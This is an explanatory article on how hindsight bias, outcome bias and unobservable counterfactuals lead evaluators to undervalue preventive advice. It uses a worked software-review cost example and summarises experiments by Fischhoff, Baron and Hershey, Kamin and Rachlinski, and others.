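# Hindsight and outcome bias in evaluating expert judgement: why avoided mistakes go uncredited

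## What preventive advice is worth, and what its evaluator sees

Preventive advice is a warning or recommendation meant to stop a harm before it occurs. For example, an engineer tells a city to close a bridge for repairs, a doctor prescribes tablets for high blood pressure, or a software reviewer asks a team to hold back a release. The precaution causes immediate expense or delay. If the advice was sound and people followed it, the harm usually doesn't occur, and whoever later judges the adviser (the evaluator, who may be a manager, a committee or an AI model) sees little besides that expense or delay.

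Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make judgements after the event, and two of the errors they describe affect how much credit an adviser gets. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to judge it more predictable than it was beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result gives the evaluator no new information about the decision's quality. Preventive advice adds a separate difficulty, because evaluators cannot count a harm that never happened.

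### A decision and its result

Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, judge a decision by what the decision maker could know at the time: the options, the probability of each possible outcome, and how good or bad it would be. The actual outcome is partly luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called every real decision a bet and thought it elementary that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

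In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto crosses good and bad decisions with good and bad results. Of the four combinations, he thinks the bad decision that turns out well, which he calls dumb luck, does the most damage, because people reward it before anyone notices the flawed reasoning. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives the example of a driver who goes a year without car insurance and has no accident or ticket. A neighbour who bought insurance and had the same quiet year is worse off by the premium.

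Results can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey separate what only the decision maker knew, what only the evaluator knows (usually the result), and what both know. An evaluator who has no idea what the decision maker knew may reasonably treat a disaster as a sign of a bad decision. If the evaluator knows everything the decision maker knew, the result is no longer evidence of how well the decision was made, but it can still provide a little information for the next decision of the same kind.

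### The value of one warning

Suppose a reviewer examines a planned software change and reports a 20% chance that it will cause a failure costing $500,000. A fix costs $20,000 and would cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss is the probability of the failure multiplied by its cost:

- without the fix, 0.20 × $500,000 = $100,000
- with the fix, 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000

The fix removes $95,000 of expected loss and costs $20,000, so the advice is worth $75,000.

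This is a simple case of what decision analysts call the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual definition for a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about the average sum of money. It is the expected monetary benefit of learning something before choosing. The $75,000 figure applies only if the team would otherwise have released the change unfixed, because advice that changes no decision has no value on this measure. It is also the value of a warning already received. If only one review in ten turned up a problem like this and the other nine turned up nothing, a review would be worth $7,500 on average before anyone knew its result.

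Meteorologists have a standard method, the cost-loss model, for deciding how likely a failure must be before protection is worth buying. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) applies it to rare hazards. If protection costs C and an unprotected event costs L, someone without a forecast does better by always protecting when the event's probability exceeds C/L. Here C/L is $20,000/$500,000, or 4%. The model assumes that protection works completely, but this fix leaves a 1% chance of failure, so the threshold rises to 5%. A reviewer who recommended the fix at a 6% risk would therefore be right, even though nothing would have gone wrong without it in 94 cases out of 100.

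Good advice can thus involve many false alarms, warnings of a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. It can involve even more for people who mainly fear very large losses. Stephenson works through a hazard that occurs on average one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The forecasting system he considers keeps average losses lowest when it warns on 8% of the days without the hazard. To limit the loss in an unusually bad month, it should warn on 23% of those days.

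Now let the reviewer give 100 such warnings, each about a separate change, and let the team make every fix. It spends $2 million. Expected failures fall from 20 to one, and expected losses from failure fall from $10 million to $500,000. The net expected saving is $7.5 million. (One failure is an average: if the changes are independent, the chance of no failure at all is about 37%, and the chance of two or more about 26%.)

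The team does not see the $7.5 million saving. In 99 cases out of 100 it sees $20,000 spent and no failure, and in 80 of those there would have been no failure even without the fix. The only visible event is the one remaining failure, which the reviewer's fix was supposed to prevent.

A second team that ignores the same warnings will probably look better at first. Each time, it saves $20,000 and has an 80% chance of avoiding a failure. After three warnings, it has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of being $60,000 ahead with no failures. Over 100 warnings, however, it can expect to lose $10 million, compared with $2.5 million for the team that listened.

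### Two histories, only one observed

Anyone who says that the fix prevented a failure is making a claim about a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the team had chosen differently. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis took a cause to be something that makes a difference, compared with what would have happened without it.

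Such claims can have a strong or a weak meaning. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the example "The umbrella kept me dry", which can mean that I would have got wet without it, or only that I would have been more likely to get wet. The reviewer's claim is the weaker kind, that the chance of failure dropped from 20% to 1%.

The source of the 20% chance of failure slightly affects what the reviewer deserves credit for, but not how much money the advice is worth. If the change contains a defect that either will or will not bring the system down, and the reviewer cannot tell which, then each release has a definite counterfactual that nobody knows. If the failure depends on real chance, there may be no fact about what a particular release would have done unfixed. The reviewer then deserves credit for cutting the risk of each of 100 releases by 19 percentage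 points, rather than for saving 19 of them outright.

Either way the evaluator cannot check the claim by looking. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Take a single unit u, which here is one software release. Let Yₜ(u) be the loss if the team makes the fix and Y꜀(u) the loss if it does not. The effect of the fix on that release is

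Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

and nobody can ever observe both terms, because the team either makes the fix or leaves it out. The missing term is the foregone outcome, the result that the option not chosen would have produced. In a gamble it may still come to light, since the roulette wheel spins whether or not anyone has bet on it. In medicine, as Baron and Hershey point out, it usually stays unknown.

Holland describes two ways round the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that like things behave alike. An engineer could run the unfixed version on a test copy of the system and watch whether it fails, which settles the matter only if the copy behaves as the live system would have done. The second gives up on the single case and estimates an average over many:

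average effect = E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀)

where E is the mean over all the releases. Releases with the fix supply the first mean and releases without it the second. This is how a clinical trial works, but a team that heeds every warning has no unfixed releases to compare with. If it skips only the fixes that look least necessary, the comparison will be skewed, because the skipped cases were probably safer to begin with.

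### The four cases

The possibilities differ in whether the failure would have occurred without the fix and whether the team made the fix. The last column assumes that the fix never causes a failure of its own.

| Without the fix | Fix made? | What the team sees | Cost to the team | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Yes | No failure (averted harm) | $20,000 | 19 in 100 fixed releases; in 1 more the failure occurs despite the fix |
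| No failure | Yes | No failure (false alarm) | $20,000 | 80 in 100 fixed releases |
| Failure | No | Failure | $500,000 | 20 in 100 unfixed releases |
| No failure | No | No failure (false alarm) | $0 | 80 in 100 unfixed releases |

An evaluator can easily tell the bottom two rows apart, because when the team ignores the warning, events show whether the failure was coming. The top two rows look identical. An averted harm, meaning one that would have occurred without the preventive act and did not occur with it, leaves the same $20,000 invoice and the same working system as a false alarm. A reviewer is therefore most likely to be proved right about a particular failure when the team ignores the warning.

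Epidemiologists have names for these possibilities. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, sorts people by how they would fare with and without an exposure, which may be harmful or protective. If the exposure is the fix, one release in 100 is "doomed" (it fails regardless), 19 are "preventive" (they fail only without the fix) and 80 are "immune" (they never fail). His remaining type, "causal", would be a release that the fix breaks. The example assumes there are none for simplicity, but this barely affects the result. With failure rates of 20% without the fix and 1% with it, the share of averted failures must lie between 19 and 20 in 100 even if the fix breaks some releases. As Suzuki says of individuals, we cannot observe which type a given release belongs to.

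Not every warning has this problem. Stephenson's table of outcomes also has four rows: a hit, a false alarm, a miss and a correct rejection. In his model a hit and a false alarm cost the user the same amount, as the top two rows do here. But the forecaster can still tell them apart by checking whether it froze, because protecting against frost doesn't change the temperature. A software fix, by contrast, prevents the event that would have shown the warning to be right.

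Scoring the reviewer as a forecaster then gives a badly wrong answer. The reviewer said 20% a hundred times and one failure followed, so the reviewer appears to have overstated the risk twentyfold. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, using a hypothetical hospital model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff see the prediction and give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The better the treatment works, the worse the model's measured accuracy can become, and clinicians may stop trusting a model that is helping them.

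### Three sources of lost credit

Baron and Hershey describe two ways that knowing the result can affect how an evaluator rates a decision. Through hindsight bias, the result changes how probable the evaluator thinks it was, and that probability changes the rating. Through outcome bias, the result changes the rating directly, even when the evaluator knows the right probabilities. The two effects can add up. The evaluator also can't see what would have happened without the advice, which is a separate problem from either bias.

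In the software example, hindsight bias may lead an evaluator to believe, after a quiet release, that the risk was never really 20%. If the remembered figure drops below 5%, the fix looks like a waste of money. Outcome bias leads an evaluator who still accepts both the 20% risk without the fix and the 1% risk with it to mark the reviewer down when the one unlucky release fails. Even an evaluator free of both biases would lack the information to identify, among the 99 quiet releases, the 19 or so that would have failed without the fix.

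## Hindsight bias: how a known result changes what seemed likely

A manager looking back at a quiet software release knows something that the reviewer did not know when giving the warning: the system stayed up. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the hindsight bias that such knowledge can produce into three forms:

- Memory distortion: people misremember their own earlier judgement. The manager put the risk at 20% before the release and now recalls having said 10%.
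- Inevitability: people come to believe that events could hardly have gone otherwise. The manager thinks that this release was never going to fail.
- Foreseeability: people believe that they themselves saw the result coming. The manager "knew it would be fine".

A person can show one form without another, for instance by recalling the 20% correctly and still thinking the release was never going to fail. Roese and Vohs called the evidence for separating the three forms sparse at the time.

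People can easily confuse hindsight bias with ordinary learning. Roese and Vohs give the example of a tumour that shows up clearly on a recent X-ray. The patient's current doctor should use that X-ray to plan treatment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that an earlier doctor should have seen the tumour on an older image that looked normal.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, with four ways it might have ended (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper). One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought well in their own mountains, and the older British commanders were used to war on the plains.

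One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one, so three of those four groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending in the light of the passage. These are the average answers of the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group:

| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told that this ending happened |
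|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made six comparisons of this kind, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. The effect could have appeared 24 times, and it did every time. Being told that an ending had happened raised the probability students gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points, with a range from 3.6 to 23.4, and roughly doubled the odds. The effect was stronger for endings that had seemed unlikely. Only about 2% of students who were told an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

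The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won gave this fact 5.8 on average. Those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those who knew no ending gave it 4.3.

Fischhoff accepted that a higher estimate is not necessarily an error, because a result can teach people something real about wars in mountains. He avoided this difficulty in his other two experiments by asking questions with a right answer. In one, 80 students learned an ending and then had to answer as they would have done without knowing it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than students who had not learned it, and this gap was not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. In the other, students had to guess the answers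 of others who had not been told the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

The guessing experiment comes closest to an evaluator's job, which is to work out what someone else could reasonably have thought at the time. The students were about as bad at this as at setting aside their own knowledge of the result. They seem to have done both by asking themselves what they would have thought.

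### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving a higher estimate, which they described as small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42), where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the result give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

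Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. People who evaluate advice judge real events, so the averages may overstate their bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people would make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from 0% to an upper limit between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

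Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the experiment in which people answer as if they did not know the ending. With 890 participants, they found an average d of 0.60, well above the usual size. The other two, by Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, failed. Both added questions about symptoms of depression, and their descriptions are so alike that they may report the same data. The meta-analyses leave little doubt that the bias exists, but its size in any one setting is much less certain.

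### Why it arises

Fischhoff's explanation was that people immediately and unknowingly absorb a result into everything else they know about an event. When they later try to remember their earlier view, they start from their new view and adjust too little.

Roese and Vohs break this process into parts. New information strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the rest inactive. People then build a causal story, and the better the story, the more inevitable the result seems. A surprising result can also produce a strong bias if people find a satisfying explanation for it.

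People also mistake the ease of explaining an outcome for a sign that it was predictable. In several experiments, participants who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than those who had to give ten, presumably because two reasons are easier to think of. The difference disappeared when the experimenters encouraged participants to attribute how easy or hard the task felt to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

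Hindsight bias may be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people showed the bias even when they learned the true values only of other, related objects. Their estimates for new objects also improved.

Motives also matter, but the evidence conflicts. The wish to see the world as predictable strengthens the bias, though the wish to avoid blame can weaken it. In *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, Pezzo and Beckstead had 153 students estimate and later recall the chances of 30 events in their own lives. Among the events that happened, the bias was smaller for the bad ones. Roese and Vohs cite other studies that found the opposite, including a study of Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters after he lost Israel's 1999 election. They suggest that people who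 had some control over a bad result say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew all along. If so, a manager who ignored a warning and then suffered the failure may be the person least likely to admit that the warning was good.

### When the event does not happen

Most of these explanations start with an event that needs explaining. Successful preventive advice usually ends with nothing happening, so it matters a great deal whether hindsight bias is as strong when there is no event.

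Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this with President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each trip, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible events, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the students, who had not known they would be asked, tried to recall their estimates. They then said which events they believed had happened.

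About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. Only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities to events they thought had not happened, which is not reliably different from chance. Other students, who had made no forecasts, were asked afterwards what they would have said, and they showed much the same pattern. Their position is close to that of an evaluator who arrives after the events.

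Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted straight lines to the typical recalled estimates. If x is the original estimate in per cent, the recalled estimate was about

- 54 + 0.37x for events believed to have happened
- 7 + 0.63x for events believed not to have happened

Students thus remembered a 20% estimate as about 61% if the event happened and just under 20% if it did not. On these figures, a team that had put the risk of failure at 20% before a release that went smoothly would remember its estimate almost exactly. It would remember an estimate of 50% as about 39%, and one of 6% as about 11%.

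This asymmetry was unexpected, and the paper offers several possible explanations. Reports that something did not happen may make little impression or be easier to set aside. The trips were also unusual in that many observers had hoped for more substantial results, so students may have remembered being surprised by what Nixon failed to achieve. A single study of two diplomatic visits cannot settle how people remember software risks, but it gives some reason to doubt that a quiet result distorts memory as much as a disaster does.

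Fischhoff's 1975 experiments suggest a somewhat larger effect. His students' estimates for four possible endings had to add up to 100%, so an average rise of 10.8 points for the reported ending lowered the other three by an average of 3.6 points each. A release has only two possible endings, so any rise in the probability of no failure lowers the probability of failure by the same amount. If learning that a release did not fail doubles the estimated odds of no failure, as his average result would imply, the probability of no failure rises from 80% to 89% and the apparent risk falls from 20% to 11%. This drop is probably too large, because he found weaker effects for endings that people already expected.

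Students in the Nixon study also forgot how often they had been surprised. Of the events they had originally rated at 5%, 16% had happened, as far as they knew. But in their recalled estimates, very few events rated below 30% had happened. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, describes the extreme case as a seemingly surprise-free past that leads to a future full of surprises. An organisation that remembers few surprises has less reason to pay for warnings about future ones.

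### A flood judged before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied how people judge a precaution. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year the city could employ a bridge operator through the winter. Without one, ice or debris might lodge under the bridge and cause a flood costing $1 million. The instructions therefore told the students to favour the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

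Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The others heard it as a trial, after the city had decided against hiring one, a barge and ice had blocked the river, and the owner of a flooded bakery had sued. The witnesses gave practically the same testimony in both versions. At the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

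The judge warned roughly half of the trial group that hindsight is always 20/20, and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone. This made no difference. Of those who heard the warning, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in earlier studies where a similar method worked, participants had to state the alternatives, not just think about them.

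The 10% threshold explains a good part of the swing from 24% to 57%, which looks much too large for a bias found to be small in meta-analyses. Combining the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report gives a mean flood estimate of about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial. This four-point difference was enough to change the majority because the estimated risk was so close to the threshold. However, students who reached the same verdict gave similar estimates in both versions, so some may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match. A trial also invites people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting.

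In the story, the city ignored an expert's advice. A civil engineer from the city's disaster commission testified that the bridge could cause a flood, and the commission's memorandum recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The commission's chairman attacked the engineer as "overzealous". Before the flood, three quarters of the students in effect sided with the chairman, and after it a majority sided with the engineer. Hindsight bias can therefore increase the credit an expert gets, but it does so when the advice was ignored and the harm occurred.

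GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* argues that people looking back also underestimate the cost of effective caution. The same memorandum listed car accidents and boat collisions among the bridge's hazards, but the trial concerned only the flood. To be safe, a city would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the flood.

Kamin and Rachlinski did not test a version in which the city hired the operator and no flood came. The closest they came was a speech by the city's lawyer, which they added for the students who heard the judge's warning. The lawyer asked these students to imagine that there had been no flood and to consider the waste of paying someone to "sit in a booth every hour of every day". If the city had taken the engineer's advice, an evaluator would have seen roughly what the lawyer described.

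### How the bias can cost an adviser credit

Hindsight bias reduces credit for an avoided mistake most directly by making a hazard that did not occur look unlikely. In the software example, the fix was worth $75,000 at a 20% risk of failure. If the evaluator later puts that risk at 11%, the fix appears to be worth about $31,000. At 5%, it appears to be worth nothing if the evaluator still thinks it left a 1% risk, or $3,750 if the evaluator thinks it removed 95% of the risk. However, neither Fischhoff's averages nor the Nixon study supports a fall as large as 20% to 5%.

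Applying these results to preventive advice is also partly an extrapolation, because most of the experiments involve no preventive act. Fischhoff's students learned how the war in the passage had ended. The manager learns how a fixed release behaved, but the reviewer's 20% estimate was for the unfixed release, which never ran. A manager who remembers the fix can explain why nothing went wrong without revising the 20%, while one who has forgotten it, or never thought it mattered much, is more likely to decide that the danger was imaginary.

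Some legal experiments involve people who acted on a suspicion. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 study by Casper, Benedict and Perry, in which students and adults called for jury service considered a claim that police had searched someone illegally. The legality of a search does not depend on what it finds, but participants were more sympathetic to the person suing when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence. The parallel with prevention is imperfect, because an empty search is some evidence that the suspicion was wrong, whereas a release without problems after a fix gives very little evidence about whether the warning was right.

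Advice can also lose credit because it seems obvious once someone has given it. The evaluator may still accept that the risk was 20% but now feel that any competent team would have spotted the problem. Advice is worth nothing if it changes no decision, so an evaluator who thinks the team had a two-in-three chance of finding the defect anyway will value the reviewer's work at $25,000 instead of $75,000.

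Researchers have long complained that people call their findings highly predictable and conclude that the studies were unnecessary. Slovic and Fischhoff opened a 1977 paper with this complaint. In their first experiment, people read about the designs of scientific studies, and some also learned a result. Those who knew the result were more confident that repeating the study would produce it again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment with 608 people and found an average effect size of d = 0.40. An essay on the website Read the Sequences argues that the effect should be strongest for findings that people understand well, since those are the easiest to fit into what they already believe. If that is right, an adviser who explains a danger clearly may get less credit for finding it than one who explains it badly.

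In the two comparisons in his 1975 paper where Fischhoff asked students what they had relied on, those who knew the ending said they had relied less on the passage and more on their general knowledge than those who did not know it. Similarly, a team that has read a good warning may come to think it already knew what the warning said.

This second loss can occur even if the evaluator judges the risk correctly, and even if the harm appears. It seems most likely when the advice identifies something the team can check for itself, such as a defect on a particular line of code. A reviewer who can say only that changes of this type fail one time in five gives the team no specific defect to recognise, and is more likely to face the suspicion that there was never any danger.

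## Outcome bias: how a result changes the rating of a decision

An evaluator can remember the reviewer's 20% estimate correctly, accept that the team would have missed the defect, and still rate the advice by how the release turned out. To show that this rating is biased, an experimenter has to rule out that the result revealed something about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a fair clue to something only the decision maker knew. For example, a patient's death could mean that the surgeon saw a warning sign and left it out of the file.

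Baron and Hershey therefore gave evaluators every relevant fact that the decision maker had, so that only the result separated them. They then measured

outcome bias = average rating after a good result − average rating after a bad result

An evaluator who judged only the decision would score zero. This design also keeps out hindsight bias. Someone who reads that 8% of patients die from an operation doesn't have to estimate the risk, and has no reason to change the figure after learning that one patient died.

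### An operation with an 8% death rate

In the first of their five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 descriptions of medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the quality of his physician's thinking in deciding to go ahead, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

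Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, a good result added 0.70 points to the rating of the decision. Students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of comparisons, higher after a failure in 9%, and the same in 46%. Every student saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably made the effect smaller.

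Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated decisions higher when they succeeded. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but they rated successful decisions 0.29 to 1.43 points higher.

In a much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave each of 692 online participants only one version of the bypass case, so that no one could be influenced by remembering an earlier answer. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Even after a death, the average ratings stayed on the positive side of the scale. The two effects are about two to three times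 the average effect of d = 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias. However, they come from one story, and participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have made the result more prominent.

Unlike participants in the original study, most people in the replication thought that results should count, with an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 in every group. Only 44 people said that results should not count. They showed the bias too (d = 0.64), though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The paper's discussion at one point describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, contrary to its own results. The students in 1988 had seen pairs of cases that differed only in the result, which may have made it easier to notice that the result was irrelevant.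 The online participants saw one decision and one result, as an evaluator at work normally does.

### From the decision to the decision maker

A low rating for one decision matters more to an adviser if it affects how people treat the adviser's next piece of advice. In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, 29 students rated physicians' decisions and predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent). The instructions said hospital staff carried out every operation, so a death could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. A good result still added 3.4 points to predicted competence. The effect is small, but it comes only from students who said results should not influence the prediction.

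In the fifth experiment, 111 students in a class on decision making said whether they would let another student choose gambles for both of them. The other student first made two choices between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a mystery deck with unknown proportions. A red card won each of them $20 and a black card won nothing. The other student always used one deck first and then switched to the other, and either won both times or lost both times.

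| Result | More willing to let the student decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The class had a good reason to prefer the loser. A black card from the mystery deck suggests that the deck holds more black cards than red, so switching away from it is sensible. A red card suggests that it holds more red cards, so the student who won with the mystery deck should have stayed with it. The class nevertheless became more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser. About 60% of the students did not change their minds, and of those whose opinions shifted in line with the result, only one gave the result as a reason for their opinion of the other student.

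### The option not taken

Preventive advice has an actual outcome and a forgone one, which the other choice would have produced. Baron and Hershey's third experiment tested whether people consider both when they rate a decision. In the medical cases, a reader may suspect that the physician knew something about the patient beyond the 8% figure. The third experiment also addressed this possible objection by using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, about which nobody can know more than the odds.

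Forty people rated 16 decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. In one story, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he would learn the gamble's result even if he refused it. The decision to gamble received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Over the four pairs of this kind, winning added 9.9 points.

In four other pairs, the person's own payment was the same in both versions and only the result of the rejected gamble changed:

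| Option chosen | Option rejected | Rating if the rejected gamble would have lost | Rating if it would have won |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain | 80% chance of $300 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 25% chance of $200 (it won) | 20% chance of $300 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| $100 for certain | 50% chance of $200 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
| $20 for certain | 10% chance of $200 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

Ratings were 5.0 points higher on average when the rejected gamble would have lost, about half the effect of the person's own result. The man who took the certain $200 looked wiser when the wheel showed that he would have won nothing by gambling, although he made the same choice and received the same money in both versions.

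If an evaluator could learn that the software release would have failed without the fix, the reviewer might get the equivalent of the 15.1. But as in medicine, what would have happened under the other choice usually stays unknown.

It is less clear how much this lowers the reviewer's rating. Every group in the experiment learned how the rejected gamble came out, so the results cannot show whether people who never learned this would give ratings closer to 15 or to 9. Full knowledge would not necessarily help the reviewer. In the software example, an evaluator with outcome bias who could see both histories would mark the reviewer up for the 19 averted failures and down for the 80 false alarms. Not knowing the foregone outcome hurts the reviewer most when the evaluator assumes that the release would have been fine.

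The effect also appears when people hand out real money. In the main experiment in *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), one student (the agent) chose between a lottery and a certain payment on behalf of another (the principal). Everyone then watched the roll of a four-sided die that determined the lottery's outcome, even if the agent had chosen the certain payment. The principal could split up to $15 of the experimenters' money in any way between their own agent and a randomly selected agent who had chosen for someone else.

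When the agent had taken the certain payment, the die roll did not affect what the principal received. Principals still gave the agent about $10.20 if the rejected lottery had lost and about $8.30 if it had won. After adjusting for the stakes and the quality of the choice, Gurdal and colleagues estimated the difference at $1.67. It fell to $0.79 when principals had to pay the agent with their own money, and to $1.07 when each dollar they gave cost them 33 cents.

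Principals did reward good decisions, paying roughly 49 cents more for every dollar by which the chosen option was better on average than the rejected one. At that rate, the luck of an unplayed lottery was worth as much to the agent as choosing an option that was $3.40 better on average.

Comparing results this way counts against precautions, because most turn out to have been unnecessary. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes an experiment designed around choices that are better overall but usually look worse afterwards. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely. Option A pays $11, $21 or $31, and option B pays $20, $30 or $10. A is clearly better, since its worst, middle and best payments each beat B's by a dollar. But B pays more in the first two states, so someone who chose A will look wrong two times out of three. Loewenfeld's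 model predicts that principals with outcome bias can reward agents for choosing the option the principals themselves like less. The software fix is similar, since it is worthwhile on average but in most cases the team would have been better off without it.

### A useless precaution that people liked

One set of cases in Baron and Hershey's second experiment points the other way. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer that is curable, but delaying treatment makes the cure more painful. She and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false positive in 20% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women like her, 40 with cancer and 190 without it would test positive, so a positive result would raise the probability to only about 17%. Since no result could justify immediate treatment, the X-ray would add cost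 and risk without any benefit.

The 41 participants didn't see it that way:

| Physician's decision | Rating if she had no cancer | Rating if she had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Order the X-ray (it was negative) | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Skip the X-ray | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The result mattered in both rows, but the choice to test mattered far more. Participants rated a worthless test followed by no harm almost 18 points higher than the correct decision to skip it, and the gap was wider when Baron and Hershey used the same cases in their fourth experiment. Participants may not have done the arithmetic, and they may have felt that a careful physician runs tests. Still, people do not always rate a precaution lower because no harm followed. They may be more generous when they recognise the precaution as normal good practice and someone else pays for it. The team that pays $20,000 for a software fix has less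 reason to be generous.

### When a bad gamble pays off

Most of these comparisons hold the decision constant, so they cannot show how much weight people give to the result compared with the quality of the decision. Mowen varied the two separately in *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*. The story was based on a dispute in Oklahoma in 1986, when the US Army Corps of Engineers held water behind a dam to avoid minor flooding and then had to release it after heavy rain, causing major flooding.

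In the second of Mowen's two studies, 109 adults imagined living below a dam on a rising river. The manager could release water early, which would certainly flood 300 homes, or hold it, which would flood all 600 homes if the rain continued and none if it stopped. In every version, the manager held the water. Some participants read that the chance of continued rain was one in three, which made holding the better choice because it would flood an average of 200 homes rather than 300. Others read that the chance was two in three, which made holding the worse choice because it would flood an average of 400. The story then ended with either clear skies or flooded homes.

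The weather accounted for 25.2% of the variation in ratings of decision quality, and the odds the manager faced accounted for 1.2%. (According to Mowen's discussion, the odds had no overall effect on this rating, but the table of results shows a small one.) Participants had understood the odds. When asked what they would have done themselves, they were more willing to hold the water if rain was unlikely.

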